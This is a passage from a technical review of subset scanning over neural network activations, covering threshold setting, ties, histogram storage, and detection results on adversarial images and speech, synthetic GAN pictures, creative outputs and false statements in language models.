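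A developer should therefore not set the detection threshold by simulating independent p-values. In the extreme case, a threshold of 393 would flag about two thirds of normal inputs. The scores of real normal inputs reflect the correlations, so they give a suitable threshold as long as those inputs aren't in the background set. Cintas and colleagues, for instance, kept 1,500 clean images separate from their 7,000 background images and compared the scores of adversarial images with those of the 1,500 clean images.

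McFowland, Speakman and Neill describe a formal version of this comparison, a randomization test. The developer draws $T$ replica datasets from normal data, scans each one and counts how many score higher than the data being tested. That number plus one, divided by $T+1$, is a p-value for the whole scan. Because the test repeats the entire search on each replica, the p-value accounts for the number of subsets searched. The test takes $T$ extra scans, but a detector for single inputs can compute the replicas' scores once and reuse them.

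Correlation between nodes makes the scan less sensitive, even with a good threshold that controls false alarms. If ten nodes always respond together, the score counts one deviation ten times. This also happens with normal inputs, so the threshold has to be higher.

### Ties and unusually low activations

Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, so a node can produce exactly zero for a large share of inputs. Suppose 60 of a node's 99 background activations are zero and 39 are positive. If the new input also produces zero, the node's p-value range is 39/100 to 1. The simplified method of Cintas and colleagues uses the upper end, 1, so the node can't contribute to the score.

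Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ties therefore bias this kind of p-value upward. With ranges, a node counts as significant in proportion to the share of its range below $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the node above, whose range is 0.39 to 1, counts as (0.50 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) = 0.18 of a significant node. A normal node then contributes $\alpha$ on average, as it should. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018) state that p-values drawn at random from such ranges are exactly uniform for normal data, even with a small background set.

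In the simplified method, ties act like a cap. If every node in a layer is zero for 80% of normal inputs, only about 20% of a normal input's p-values can be below 1. Without a cap, a normal input's score then falls from $0.37J$ to about $0.2J \ln 5 = 0.32J$. With a cap of 0.05, ties make almost no difference.

Nodes that are zero for every background input can inflate the score, because any positive activation at such a node, however small, gets the lowest possible p-value. With 7,000 background images, ten such activations would add about 89 to the score, even if they were too weak to affect the network's answer.

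The p-values described so far are also one-sided, because only unusually high activations get low p-values. Suppose a node's background activations are 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the new input produces an activation of 0. This is lower than every background activation, but its p-value range is an unremarkable 4/5 to 1. The scan will therefore miss an anomaly that mainly turns nodes off.

A developer can reverse the comparison to look for low activations, which gives this node a range of 0 to 1/5. For disease counts, Neill suggests running one scan for increases and one for decreases, then keeping the higher score. The same approach works for activations, but normal inputs then have two chances to score highly, so the detection threshold has to rise. The approach also can't detect that an anomaly has turned a node off if that node is often zero for normal inputs.

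### Storing the background activations

The detector needs the background activations whenever it scores an input. Cintas and colleagues give the example of a layer with 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 nodes. In that layer alone, 7,000 background images produce about 115 million activations, which take up about 460 megabytes at four bytes each. Stored activations can also reveal information about the images that produced them, which matters if those are medical photographs.

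Akumu and colleagues replace the stored activations with a histogram for each node that counts the background activations in each of at most ten intervals. Any value that makes up more than 10% of a node's activations, as zero often does, gets its own interval. The detector finds the interval that contains the new activation. It then computes the lower end of the p-value range from the number of background activations in higher intervals, and the upper end from the number in the same or higher intervals.

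They tested this on a network that generates paintings, using 500 background samples and a layer of 32,768 nodes. Histograms cut memory use from 834 to 570 megabytes and the time to compute the p-values from 0.033 to 0.009 seconds. The test seems to need much of that memory whatever the layer size, since the original method used 669 megabytes even for 1,000 nodes. Going from 1,000 nodes to the full layer added 165 megabytes with stored activations and 86 with histograms. With histograms, the time per input also stayed the same as the background set grew. Building them took 34 seconds, while fitting a smooth curve to each node's activations took about 40 minutes.

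The main risk is losing detail among the highest activations, since all activations in the same interval get the same p-value range. Akumu and colleagues compared the p-values from histograms with the originals and found that the largest gap between their cumulative distributions averaged 0.04 to 0.06 per node. A gap that size matters little around a p-value of 0.5 but could matter a lot for a scan with a cap of 0.05. Using histograms didn't noticeably reduce detection in their three tests, one of which used adversarial images of handwritten digits.

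## What scanning single inputs has detected

The first experiments with scanning in neural networks tested it on adversarial images, which are easy to make in large numbers from clean ones. Scanning detected many of them in some layers but did worse than guessing in other layers of the same network.

### The first test, on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Speakman and colleagues scanned a small image classifier with 96,800 nodes, trained on CIFAR-10, using 9,000 clean images as the background set. They used two attacks. The fast-gradient attack takes the signed step of size ε that ODIN reverses, so it raises the classifier's error. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still produces a wrong answer, so it usually alters the picture less.

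| Attack | AUROC of the scan |
|---|---|
| Fast-gradient, ε = 0.05 | 0.942 |
| Fast-gradient, ε = 0.01 | about 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Speakman and colleagues also scored all the nodes together, without searching for a subset, and got an AUROC of 0.825 at ε = 0.05. Searching for a subset cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 17.5% to 5.8%, which is good evidence that the attack affects only some of the nodes. But the scan performed close to chance on weaker attacks, which a careful attacker would prefer. Speakman and colleagues did not claim to beat the best existing detectors.

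### Scanning an autoencoder

Two years later, Cintas and colleagues scanned an autoencoder instead of the classifier under attack. They trained the autoencoder on clean images, computed attacks against the classifier, and gave the altered images to the autoencoder. The autoencoder had only 4,385 parameters for the grayscale datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and 52,975 for CIFAR-10.

The experiments also used three attacks besides the fast-gradient one. The basic iterative method repeats the fast-gradient step many times with a smaller step size. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that moves an input across the classifier's decision boundary. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's predictions and finds the boundary by trial and error. The adversarial test set contained only pictures that had fooled the classifier.

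The scan can use one layer's activations or treat each pixel's reconstruction error as an activation. The second version allows a comparison with two detectors that use the same errors. One takes their mean, and the other is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around normal data. The table gives AUROCs, with ε = 0.01 for the first two attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset and attack | Scan of first-layer activations | Scan of errors | Mean error | One-class SVM |
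|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, basic iterative | 0.964 | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.478 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast-gradient | 0.974 | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool | 0.965 | 0.599 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | 0.859 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.546 |
| MNIST, basic iterative | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.624 |
| MNIST, fast-gradient | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.624 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.574 | 0.637 |
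| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.619 | 0.537 |

On the digits, scanning the errors worked much better than averaging them, but on the clothing it was usually only slightly better. Cintas and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoder reproduced clothing less well. If a clean picture contains many badly reconstructed pixels, some group of them can score highly by chance.

The search probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The scan also compares each pixel's error with the errors at that same pixel in clean pictures, while the mean combines the raw errors. The corners of an MNIST picture are always black, so a faint brightening there can give those pixels the lowest possible p-value while hardly changing the mean. Cintas and colleagues plotted the pixels that the scan selected and observed that pixels outside the object's outline distinguished the adversarial pictures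 from clean ones. Clean pictures in both grayscale datasets have uniform black backgrounds, which probably make small amounts of noise unusually easy to detect. A simple check that the corners are exactly black might also do well.

The results on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such background, fit this explanation. Cintas and colleagues compared scanning with Defense-GAN on this dataset, using only fast-gradient attacks. Defense-GAN searches for the picture closest to the input that its generative network can produce, and uses the remaining difference as the anomaly score.

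| Dataset | ε | Defense-GAN | Scan of errors | Scan of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.353 | 0.672 | 0.974 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.710 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.813 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.935 | 0.997 |

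Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so an ε of 0.10 can change a color by about 25 of 255 brightness levels. At that strength the scan reached only 0.755 on CIFAR-10, and Cintas and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results for weaker attacks. In the 2018 study, scanning the attacked classifier reached 0.942 at an ε of 0.05. If both papers measure ε on the same scale, the older setup detected weaker attacks on the same dataset, but the networks differ too much for a close comparison.

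Defense-GAN is also a weak baseline on CIFAR-10, where it never did meaningfully better than guessing. The mean error and the one-class SVM would have been useful comparisons there, but the paper reports their results only for the grayscale datasets.

There is also no comparison with harmless noise. The autoencoder processes only a picture with small changes spread across it, not the classifier's answer, so random noise of the same strength might produce equally high scores in the first layer. If so, the method detects altered pixels rather than attacks, and a skin clinic would get false alarms from a camera with a slightly noisier sensor.

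### Contaminated training data

A developer who collects training pictures from the internet can't be sure that they are all clean. Cintas and colleagues retrained the Fashion-MNIST autoencoder with adversarial pictures making up 1% or 9% of its training data. For the basic iterative attack, the first layer's AUROC fell from 0.964 with clean training data to 0.909 with 1% and 0.823 with 9%. The pooling layer that follows it and shrinks its output had slightly higher AUROCs of 0.972, 0.928 and 0.850 under the same conditions.

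The background set was clean in these runs, though, and contaminating it would directly affect the p-values. Suppose an attack always pushes the same ten nodes above their normal range. With 7,000 clean background pictures, those nodes get the lowest possible p-value and together score about 89. If 70 of the background pictures (1%) are adversarial, a new adversarial picture ranks somewhere among them, so the ten nodes' p-values are around 0.005 and their score is about 53. If 9% are adversarial, the p-values rise to about 0.045 and the score falls to 31. A developer would have to check the background set at least as carefully as the training data.

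### Adversarial speech

In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) applied the same scan to speech recognition. An attacker adds a quiet disturbance to a recording so that the recognizer transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. The altered recording can be 99.9% similar to the original.

Akinwande and colleagues tested two speech recognizers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Carlini and Wagner devised the attack on DeepSpeech, as well as the image attack above. The attack on Lingvo hides its changes beneath louder sounds so that listeners don't notice them. Longer recordings produce more activations, so the researchers cut every recording's activations to the length of the shortest. They capped α at 0.5 and scanned four layers of each recognizer separately. The table gives the AUROCs in the paper's layer order.

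| Recognizer and recordings | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.568 | 0.038 | 0.982 | 0.527 |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.571 | 0.479 |

An existing detector, which checks whether successive parts of a recording fit together as they do in natural speech, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.930 on DeepSpeech. The scan's best layers did somewhat better, but those figures are for the best of four layers. Each DeepSpeech test also had only 90 adversarial and 200 clean recordings, which gives an AUROC near 0.97 a standard error of about 0.01, so it is safer to call the two methods comparable. Unlike defenses that compress or smooth the sound, the scan doesn't alter the recording, so it doesn't make the transcription of clean speech worse.

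### Layers that score below chance

Scanning the second DeepSpeech layer gave an AUROC of 0.038 on LibriSpeech, so adversarial recordings almost always scored as less anomalous than clean ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.962, close to the best layer's 0.982.

The autoencoder had the same problem. Its first three convolutional layers compress the picture and the last four rebuild it.

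| Convolutional layer | Fashion-MNIST, basic iterative | Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | MNIST, basic iterative | MNIST, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.964 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| Third | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 0.617 |
| Fourth | 0.403 | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.349 |
| Fifth | 0.413 | 0.282 | 0.228 | 0.161 |
| Sixth | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.255 |
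| Seventh (output) | 0.594 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.882 |

The table leaves out the upsampling layers between the later convolutional layers. These layers enlarge the picture by copying each activation several times, which multiplies every input's score by the same number and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Cintas and colleagues attribute the loss of detection to compression. The autoencoder keeps only basic features, so an adversarial picture ends up looking like a normal one. That would account for AUROCs near 0.5, such as those in the third layer on Fashion-MNIST, but not for the AUROC of 0.161, which is well below chance.

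Speakman and colleagues had already described an "interference" pattern in 2018. In their account, anomalous activations in the shallow layers suppress the activity that the original image would have caused deeper in the network. For example, an adversarial version of a dog picture activates the deep nodes that respond to dogs less strongly than the clean picture does. The scan looks for high activations, finds fewer than usual and gives the adversarial picture a low score. Unlike compression, interference therefore predicts AUROCs below 0.5.

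### Interference or a one-sided score

The low AUROCs could also come mainly from the one-sided p-values. If an attack mostly lowers an input's activations, these p-values make the input look more normal than a clean one. This could happen without strong activity in the shallow layers suppressing anything, though interference would be one reason for the activations to fall. A developer might be able to recover the lost detection by scanning for low activations as well.

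Suppose a layer has ten nodes and the scan has a cap of 0.2. A normal input with evenly spread p-values of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on scores 3.8, whether the scan looks for high or low activations. An attack could affect this layer in several ways:

| Effect of the attack on the layer | Scan for high activations | Scan for low activations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers every activation, so that p-values for high activations are 0.80 to 0.99 | 0 | about 16 |
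| Flattens the pattern, so that all p-values are 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves a normal pattern | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the activations fall, the scan for low activations detects the attack. If the pattern flattens, both scans put the attack below normal inputs. Interference could mean either of these, since suppressing a pattern can lower its high activations without making any activation unusually low. (The flattened case depends on the cap. Without one, ten p-values of 0.5 would score 6.9, more than the normal input.)

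The published results make the last row unlikely for the layers with very low AUROCs. DeepSpeech's third layer computes its activations from those of the second, so any information about the attack in the third layer must also be in the second. On LibriSpeech, the AUROC rose from 0.038 in the second layer to 0.982 in the third. Similarly, for pictures of digits altered by HopSkipJump, the AUROC rose from 0.255 in the autoencoder's sixth layer to 0.882 in the seventh.

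A negative weight can reverse the direction of a change from one layer to the next. If a node has a weight of −1 for an activation that falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its total rises by 0.6. DeepSpeech does not fit a simple version of interference well, because its layer with low scores comes before the one with high scores.

Later work from the same research group supports the one-sided explanation. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues scanned language models' activations to detect false, toxic or stereotyped sentences, once for high activations and once for low. In a test where half the sentences contained stereotypes, the high scan found 91% of them and the low scan 90%. The two scans selected almost entirely different nodes, with an average overlap of less than one node in a layer of 4,096. In a test where 10% of the sentences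 were toxic, each scan alone found 38% or 39% of the toxic sentences, and the two combined found 48% with little loss of precision.

These results show that anomalous inputs can raise the activations of some nodes and lower those of others, so a one-sided scan misses part of the evidence. This may not have caused the low AUROCs in the earlier studies, though. The high scan alone worked well on the stereotypes, and Rateike and colleagues scanned groups of sentences for unusual content, not single inputs for adversarial noise.

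A layer's scores can also be reversed when the inputs aren't adversarial and the method doesn't use p-values. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* computed an energy score from every layer of several image classifiers. OOD pictures should have higher energy than normal pictures under this method, but they had lower energy in some of the layers that separated the two best. The paper reports each layer's AUROC in whichever direction gave the higher value.

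But deep layers don't always respond weakly to anomalies. *ReAct* (2021) found abnormally high activations in the layer before the logits when an ImageNet classifier processed OOD photographs of plants. If interference is real, it may be specific to adversarial noise or to particular networks.

Scanning the same layers for low activations would test these explanations with little compute, since it only requires new p-values from stored activations. An AUROC well above 0.5 would support the one-sided explanation. An AUROC below 0.5 in both directions, with a low cap, would suggest a flattened pattern. The scan would work better with the totals before ReLU. Akinwande and colleagues used activations after ReLU, where a node that is often zero for clean inputs can't fall below that.

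Testing interference itself would require changing the network's activity. A researcher could replace the activations of the most anomalous first-layer nodes with those from the clean version of the same picture, then compute the remaining layers. If the deeper activations returned to normal, that would mean the shallow anomalies had caused the suppression. Neither Cintas and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues report any of these tests. For now, the one-sided score seems the better explanation for the reversed layers, and interference remains a possible reason for the fall in activations.

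### Choosing a layer without seeing the results

Akinwande and colleagues left the choice of layer to future work. The best layers reached AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.982 on the two DeepSpeech tests and 0.755 on Lingvo, but one of the four layers picked at random would average 0.58, 0.53 and 0.57, respectively.

Little of this difference is due to chance. With 1,500 clean and 1,500 adversarial pictures, the AUROC of a useless layer varies by only about 0.01 between samples, so the best of 13 useless layers would typically reach about 0.52. The best of four on Lingvo's smaller test would reach about 0.54. The high AUROCs therefore reflect real detection in those layers, but a developer has to find the right layer before the anomalies arrive.

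Always using the first layer would have worked for the autoencoder, where the first convolutional layer or the pooling layer after it did best on every attack. But on DeepSpeech it would have given AUROCs of 0.283 and 0.568. Akumu and colleagues tested their histograms on the layer that had been most discriminative in each earlier paper, so their tests also relied on a choice made in hindsight.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured how much detection suffers when the best layer isn't known in advance. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and far-OOD pictures as the anomalies, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.912 on the logits and 0.960 on the best hidden layer, chosen after seeing the results. The best of three methods that combined all the layers without this knowledge reached 0.890, which is worse than using the logits alone. Even the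 best hidden layer sometimes did worse than the logits. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 0.761 on far-OOD pictures, compared with 0.909 for the logits.

The best layer also depends on the kind of anomaly. In the same paper, early layers seemed good at detecting blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures, while later layers tended to be best for new classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) likewise found that most of the networks it tested detected OOD pictures best near the final layer. Adversarial noise changes the fine detail of a picture, which may be why the autoencoder's first layer detected it so well. If the skin clinic chose a layer by testing adversarial photographs, it might get one that detects camera noise but misses an unknown disease.

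One way to avoid choosing between early and late layers is to combine them. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used this approach to detect OOD, adversarial and noisy inputs, and generally did better than the detectors it was compared with.

*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing layers using only normal data. It uses medical networks that match images to written descriptions, and takes the strength of the best match as a confidence score. Early layers detected anomalies best in microscope images of tissue, and middle layers did best in brain scans. The method tries sets of up to four layers, always including the last, and keeps the set whose average scores for normal images are most concentrated.

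With one network, this raised the AUROC for far-OOD images from 0.086 to 0.992 when brain scans were the normal data. With another network, it lowered the AUROC for near-OOD tissue images from 0.527 to 0.364. Even when scores on normal images are concentrated, anomalous images may score similarly, higher or lower.

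## Scanning for a group of anomalous inputs

Scanning inputs individually compares each one only with the background set. If an anomaly slightly raises the same few activations in many inputs, each input can look normal by itself, even though normal inputs would rarely share that pattern. Group-based scanning searches a batch for a subset of inputs that have unusually high activations at the same subset of nodes.

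Speakman, Cintas and colleagues (2020) describe a group of anomalous inputs as "weird together" in *Deep Mining*. They used the basic iterative method to add adversarial noise to CIFAR-10 images, then scanned the activations of a 20-layer classifier. Detection improved as the share of noisy images in the batch rose.

### Patterns too weak to see in one input

Suppose the skin clinic receives 100 photographs, and 20 of them show a vascular lesion, the disease absent from training. In a layer of 100 nodes, the disease gives all 20 photographs a p-value of 0.1 at the same five nodes. Each of these photographs scores about 40 when scanned alone without a cap on α. Normal photographs average 37 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a score of 40 doesn't stand out. But the 20 photographs and five nodes together contain 100 p-values of 0.1, which score 100 ln 10 ≈ 230.

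A normal batch can also score highly by chance, because the search covers $2^{100}$ sets of photographs and $2^{100}$ sets of nodes. If the p-values are independent, the probability that any particular combination scores $s$ or more at a fixed α is at most $e^{-s}$. The expected number of combinations that reach $s$ is then at most $2^{200}e^{-s}$, which falls below one when $s$ exceeds 200 ln 2 ≈ 139. Normal batches should therefore rarely score much above 139. In general, $m$ anomalous inputs that share $k$ nodes with p-values of $p$ stand out clearly if

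$$m\,k\,\ln\frac{1}{p} > (M+J)\ln 2$$

for a batch of $M$ inputs and a layer of $J$ nodes. The left side depends on the number of anomalous inputs, but the right side doesn't. With ten lesion photographs instead of 20, the group would score only 115, and chance patterns could hide it.

A test of whether the whole batch has shifted would give only weak evidence of the anomaly in the example. The average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.496, or 1.4 standard deviations, because 99% of the p-values are normal. The test also wouldn't identify the 20 photographs. It would suit a case where a new camera slightly changed all 100 photographs, because there would be no smaller group to find.

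### Alternating between inputs and nodes

The detector can't score all $2^{M+J}$ combinations, so it improves one half of the combination at a time:

1. It computes a p-value for every input at every node, which gives a matrix with $M$ rows and $J$ columns.
2. It picks a random set of nodes.
3. Keeping those nodes fixed, it ranks the inputs by their share of p-values at or below α. It scores the top input, the top two and so on, repeats this for each α, and keeps the best group of inputs.
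4. Keeping those inputs fixed, it chooses the best group of nodes in the same way.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the score stops rising.
6. It starts again from other random sets and keeps the highest score overall.

Steps 3 and 4 are each exact because of the LTSS property. When the nodes are fixed, every input contributes the same number of p-values, so the best group of any given size consists of the inputs with the largest number of p-values significant at α. The detector can therefore find the best of $2^M$ groups by scoring only $M$ of them for each α, although the result is exact only for the values of α it tries.

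The search always stops, because the score never falls from one step to the next and there are finitely many combinations of inputs and nodes. But the procedure as a whole can miss the highest-scoring combination, because it stops when neither changing the inputs alone nor changing the nodes alone would raise the score, even if changing both at once would.

### A matrix worked by hand

These are invented p-values for five photographs at six nodes:

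| Photograph | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

α stays at 0.1 throughout to keep the arithmetic short. Scanned one at a time, A, B and D each have three significant nodes and score 3 ln 10 = 6.9, while C scores 4.6 and E scores 2.3. These scores don't show that A and B share a pattern that D lacks.

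Suppose the group scan starts from nodes 1 and 4. Photographs A, B, C and D each have one significant p-value at those nodes, and E has none. The best group is A to D, where half of the eight p-values are significant and the Berk-Jones score is 4.1. With those four photographs fixed, the best nodes are 1, 2 and 3, and the score rises to 11.2. With those nodes fixed, the best group is A, B and C, and the score rises to 15.4. The best nodes for these three photographs are still 1, 2 and 3, so the scan stops.

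The final group includes C's p-value of 0.30 at node 3, which isn't significant. A scan of a single input never selects such a node, but a group scan has to include the p-value of every chosen input at every chosen node. Dropping either C or node 3 would lower the score to 13.8.

If the scan had started from nodes 4, 5 and 6, it would have chosen D alone, with a score of 6.9. The best nodes for D are 4, 5 and 6, so the scan would have stopped there. It could have found the better group only by restarting.

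### Finding synthetic images

The most detailed test of group scanning used pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which makes pictures, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubsetGAN, which scans the discriminator's activations. In most tests, the background set contained 5,000 real pictures, and the test batches drew on another 1,000 real and 1,500 synthetic pictures.

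The group scan's AUROC measures how well its score separates batches that contain some synthetic pictures from batches that contain none. For single pictures, AUROC measures how well the score separates synthetic pictures from real ones. The StarGAN pictures in the table are real faces with changed attributes, such as hair color, and the DCGAN pictures are generated handwritten digits.

| GAN and convolutional layer | Batches, 50% synthetic | Batches with a smaller share | Single pictures |
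|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, first | 1.000 | 0.478 (20%) | 0.225 |
| StarGAN, third | 1.000 | 1.000 (20%) | 0.961 |
| StarGAN, sixth | 1.000 | 0.888 (20%) | 0.258 |
| DCGAN, second | 1.000 | 0.781 (30%) | 0.956 |
| DCGAN, fourth | 0.062 | 0.191 (30%) | 0.380 |

A high AUROC for batches doesn't by itself show that searching for a shared pattern helps, because a batch contains much more evidence than one picture. For PGGAN, which generates whole faces, the AUROC was 0.950 for single pictures and 0.999 for batches. If single-picture scores follow bell curves of equal width, averaging them over a batch of 100, half of it synthetic, would also give an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

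Results from the first and sixth StarGAN layers are better evidence for group scanning. Edited faces scored lower than real ones individually, so averaging their scores would have ranked the batches in the wrong order. The group scan separated the batches perfectly, which suggests that the edited faces share a set of nodes with slightly raised activations.

The fourth DCGAN layer shows the opposite effect. Synthetic digits scored slightly below real ones when scanned individually and much further below when scanned in groups. As in the autoencoder's reversed layers, the one-sided p-values could be the cause. If so, each synthetic digit in a batch would add fewer low p-values to the scan than a real digit would. The choice of layer therefore still matters when scanning in groups.

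The scan scores the batch and also labels the pictures it selects as synthetic. Precision is the share of selected pictures that are synthetic, and recall is the share of synthetic pictures that the scan selects. The table gives results for one of the better PGGAN layers, averaged over 200 runs. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Share of synthetic pictures | Precision | Recall | Share of real pictures wrongly selected |
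|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.900 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.909 | 0.900 | 6% |
| 30% | 0.859 | 0.904 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.759 | 0.912 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.483 | 0.938 | 11% |

Precision falls by about half, partly because a batch with fewer synthetic pictures has more real ones to select by mistake. If the scan had still selected only 6% of the real pictures when synthetic pictures made up 10% of the batch, precision would have been about 0.65. The rest of the fall comes from a weaker pattern. Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning pictures individually at that share or below.

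They also report that SubsetGAN consistently outperformed two existing detectors, FakeSpotter and AutoGAN. It was clearly better on edited faces, with a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.999, compared with 0.901 and 0.865 for FakeSpotter. But FakeSpotter was better at labeling pictures of wholly synthetic faces, with a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.987, compared with 0.941 and 0.900 for SubsetGAN. On those faces, SubsetGAN was ahead only in AUROC, and its AUROC was for whole batches.

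The discriminators came from the same GANs that had made the pictures, but a developer usually wouldn't know which GAN was used. Cintas and colleagues therefore also scanned two general classifiers that had been trained on labeled fakes from several sources, and got batch AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.994. This version of the method therefore relies on anomalous training data.

The search was practical on a desktop computer. Scanning one layer took 62 seconds for a single picture and 249 seconds for 1,000 pictures, or about a quarter of a second per picture. Developers can also check a result by comparing the nodes selected in repeated scans of different batches. If the nodes are consistently similar, the pattern is less likely to be due to chance. In the DCGAN tests, batches of real pictures produced no consistent group of nodes, while batches with synthetic pictures produced recognizable patterns.

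### Scanning for creative output

In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) used the same search to look for creative pictures in a generative model's output. The pictures came from an ordinary decoder, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures, and from a "creative" version of it that switches on some usually quiet nodes. Nine people labeled 500 pictures per dataset. "Creative" meant different from the training data and also meaningful or useful, as Cintas, Das and colleagues (2021) explained in an earlier version with the same title.

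| Dataset and what the scan covered | Batches, 50% creative | Batches, 10% creative | Single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, activations | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.531 |
| MNIST, pixels | 0.971 | 0.791 | 0.255 |
| Fashion-MNIST, activations | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.596 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.952 | 0.743 | 0.381 |
| Both combined, activations | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.626 |
| Both combined, pixels | 0.921 | 0.713 | 0.490 |

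Single creative pictures were almost undetectable from their activations, but the scan detected batches in which only one picture in ten was creative. This clearly shows the advantage of scanning a group. The result at 10% is also much better than SubsetGAN's, so there is no fixed share of anomalous inputs at which the method stops working.

It is less clear that the scan detected creativity. The creative decoder works by activating nodes that are normally quiet, and the scan looks for unusually high activations, so the scan may have found only the nodes that the decoder had switched on. A better test would use only pictures from the creative decoder and check whether the scan can separate those that people found creative from those they didn't.

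Cintas and colleagues also scanned ArtGAN, which generates paintings, and showed the selected pictures to ten volunteers. On average, the volunteers judged 78% of the pictures creative. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what percentage of randomly chosen paintings the same volunteers would have judged creative.

### False statements in language models

In their main test, Rateike and colleagues applied group scanning to true statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" and false ones such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". They ran each sentence through a language model and scanned the activations of one layer. The background set contained 1,500 true sentences, and each test batch had 800 sentences, 10% of them false.

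Rateike and colleagues tried two ways to scan in both directions. The first flags every sentence that either the high scan or the low scan selects. The second uses two-tailed p-values, which are low if an activation is extreme in either direction. It scans in three rounds, removing the sentences it finds before the next round, and flags all the sentences found.

They compared both with a supervised classifier trained on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about other topics, such as animals and inventions. The table gives results for OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

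| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share of sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Supervised classifier | 0.330 | 0.742 | 22.5% |
| 20 | High and low scans | 0.450 | 0.605 | 13.4% |
| 20 | Two-tailed, three rounds | 0.160 | 0.734 | 47.9% |
| 24 | Supervised classifier | 0.274 | 0.752 | 27.5% |
| 24 | High and low scans | 0.693 | 0.418 | 7.6% |
| 24 | Two-tailed, three rounds | 0.149 | 0.685 | 47.1% |

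Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 0.10. Combining high and low scans was more precise than the classifier but missed more false sentences, and Rateike and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly. For BERT, an older and smaller model, every method had a precision between 0.09 and 0.12 at layer 10, so neither the scans nor the classifier did much better than random flagging.

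The scan had an advantage in this comparison because its background set consisted of true sentences about cities, the topic of the test, while the classifier was trained on no sentences about cities. A classifier trained on that topic would be a stronger baseline, but it would need labeled false sentences, which the scan doesn't. The activations may also reflect that "Surrey" and "Kenya" rarely occur together, rather than that the sentence is false. In that case, a true but surprising sentence would also look false.

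The precision of 0.693 at layer 24 is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.272 across ten test batches. A separate breakdown in the paper, apparently for the same layer and method, gives a precision of only 0.191 when 10% of the sentences are false. It also shows how the results change with the share of anomalous sentences:

| Share anomalous | False: precision, recall | Toxic: precision, recall | Stereotyped: precision, recall |
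|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.191, 0.462 | 0.153, 0.480 | 0.092, 0.345 |
| 20% | 0.931, 0.288 | 0.317, 0.416 | 0.235, 0.464 |
| 50% | 1.000, 0.256 | 0.740, 0.196 | 0.877, 0.943 |

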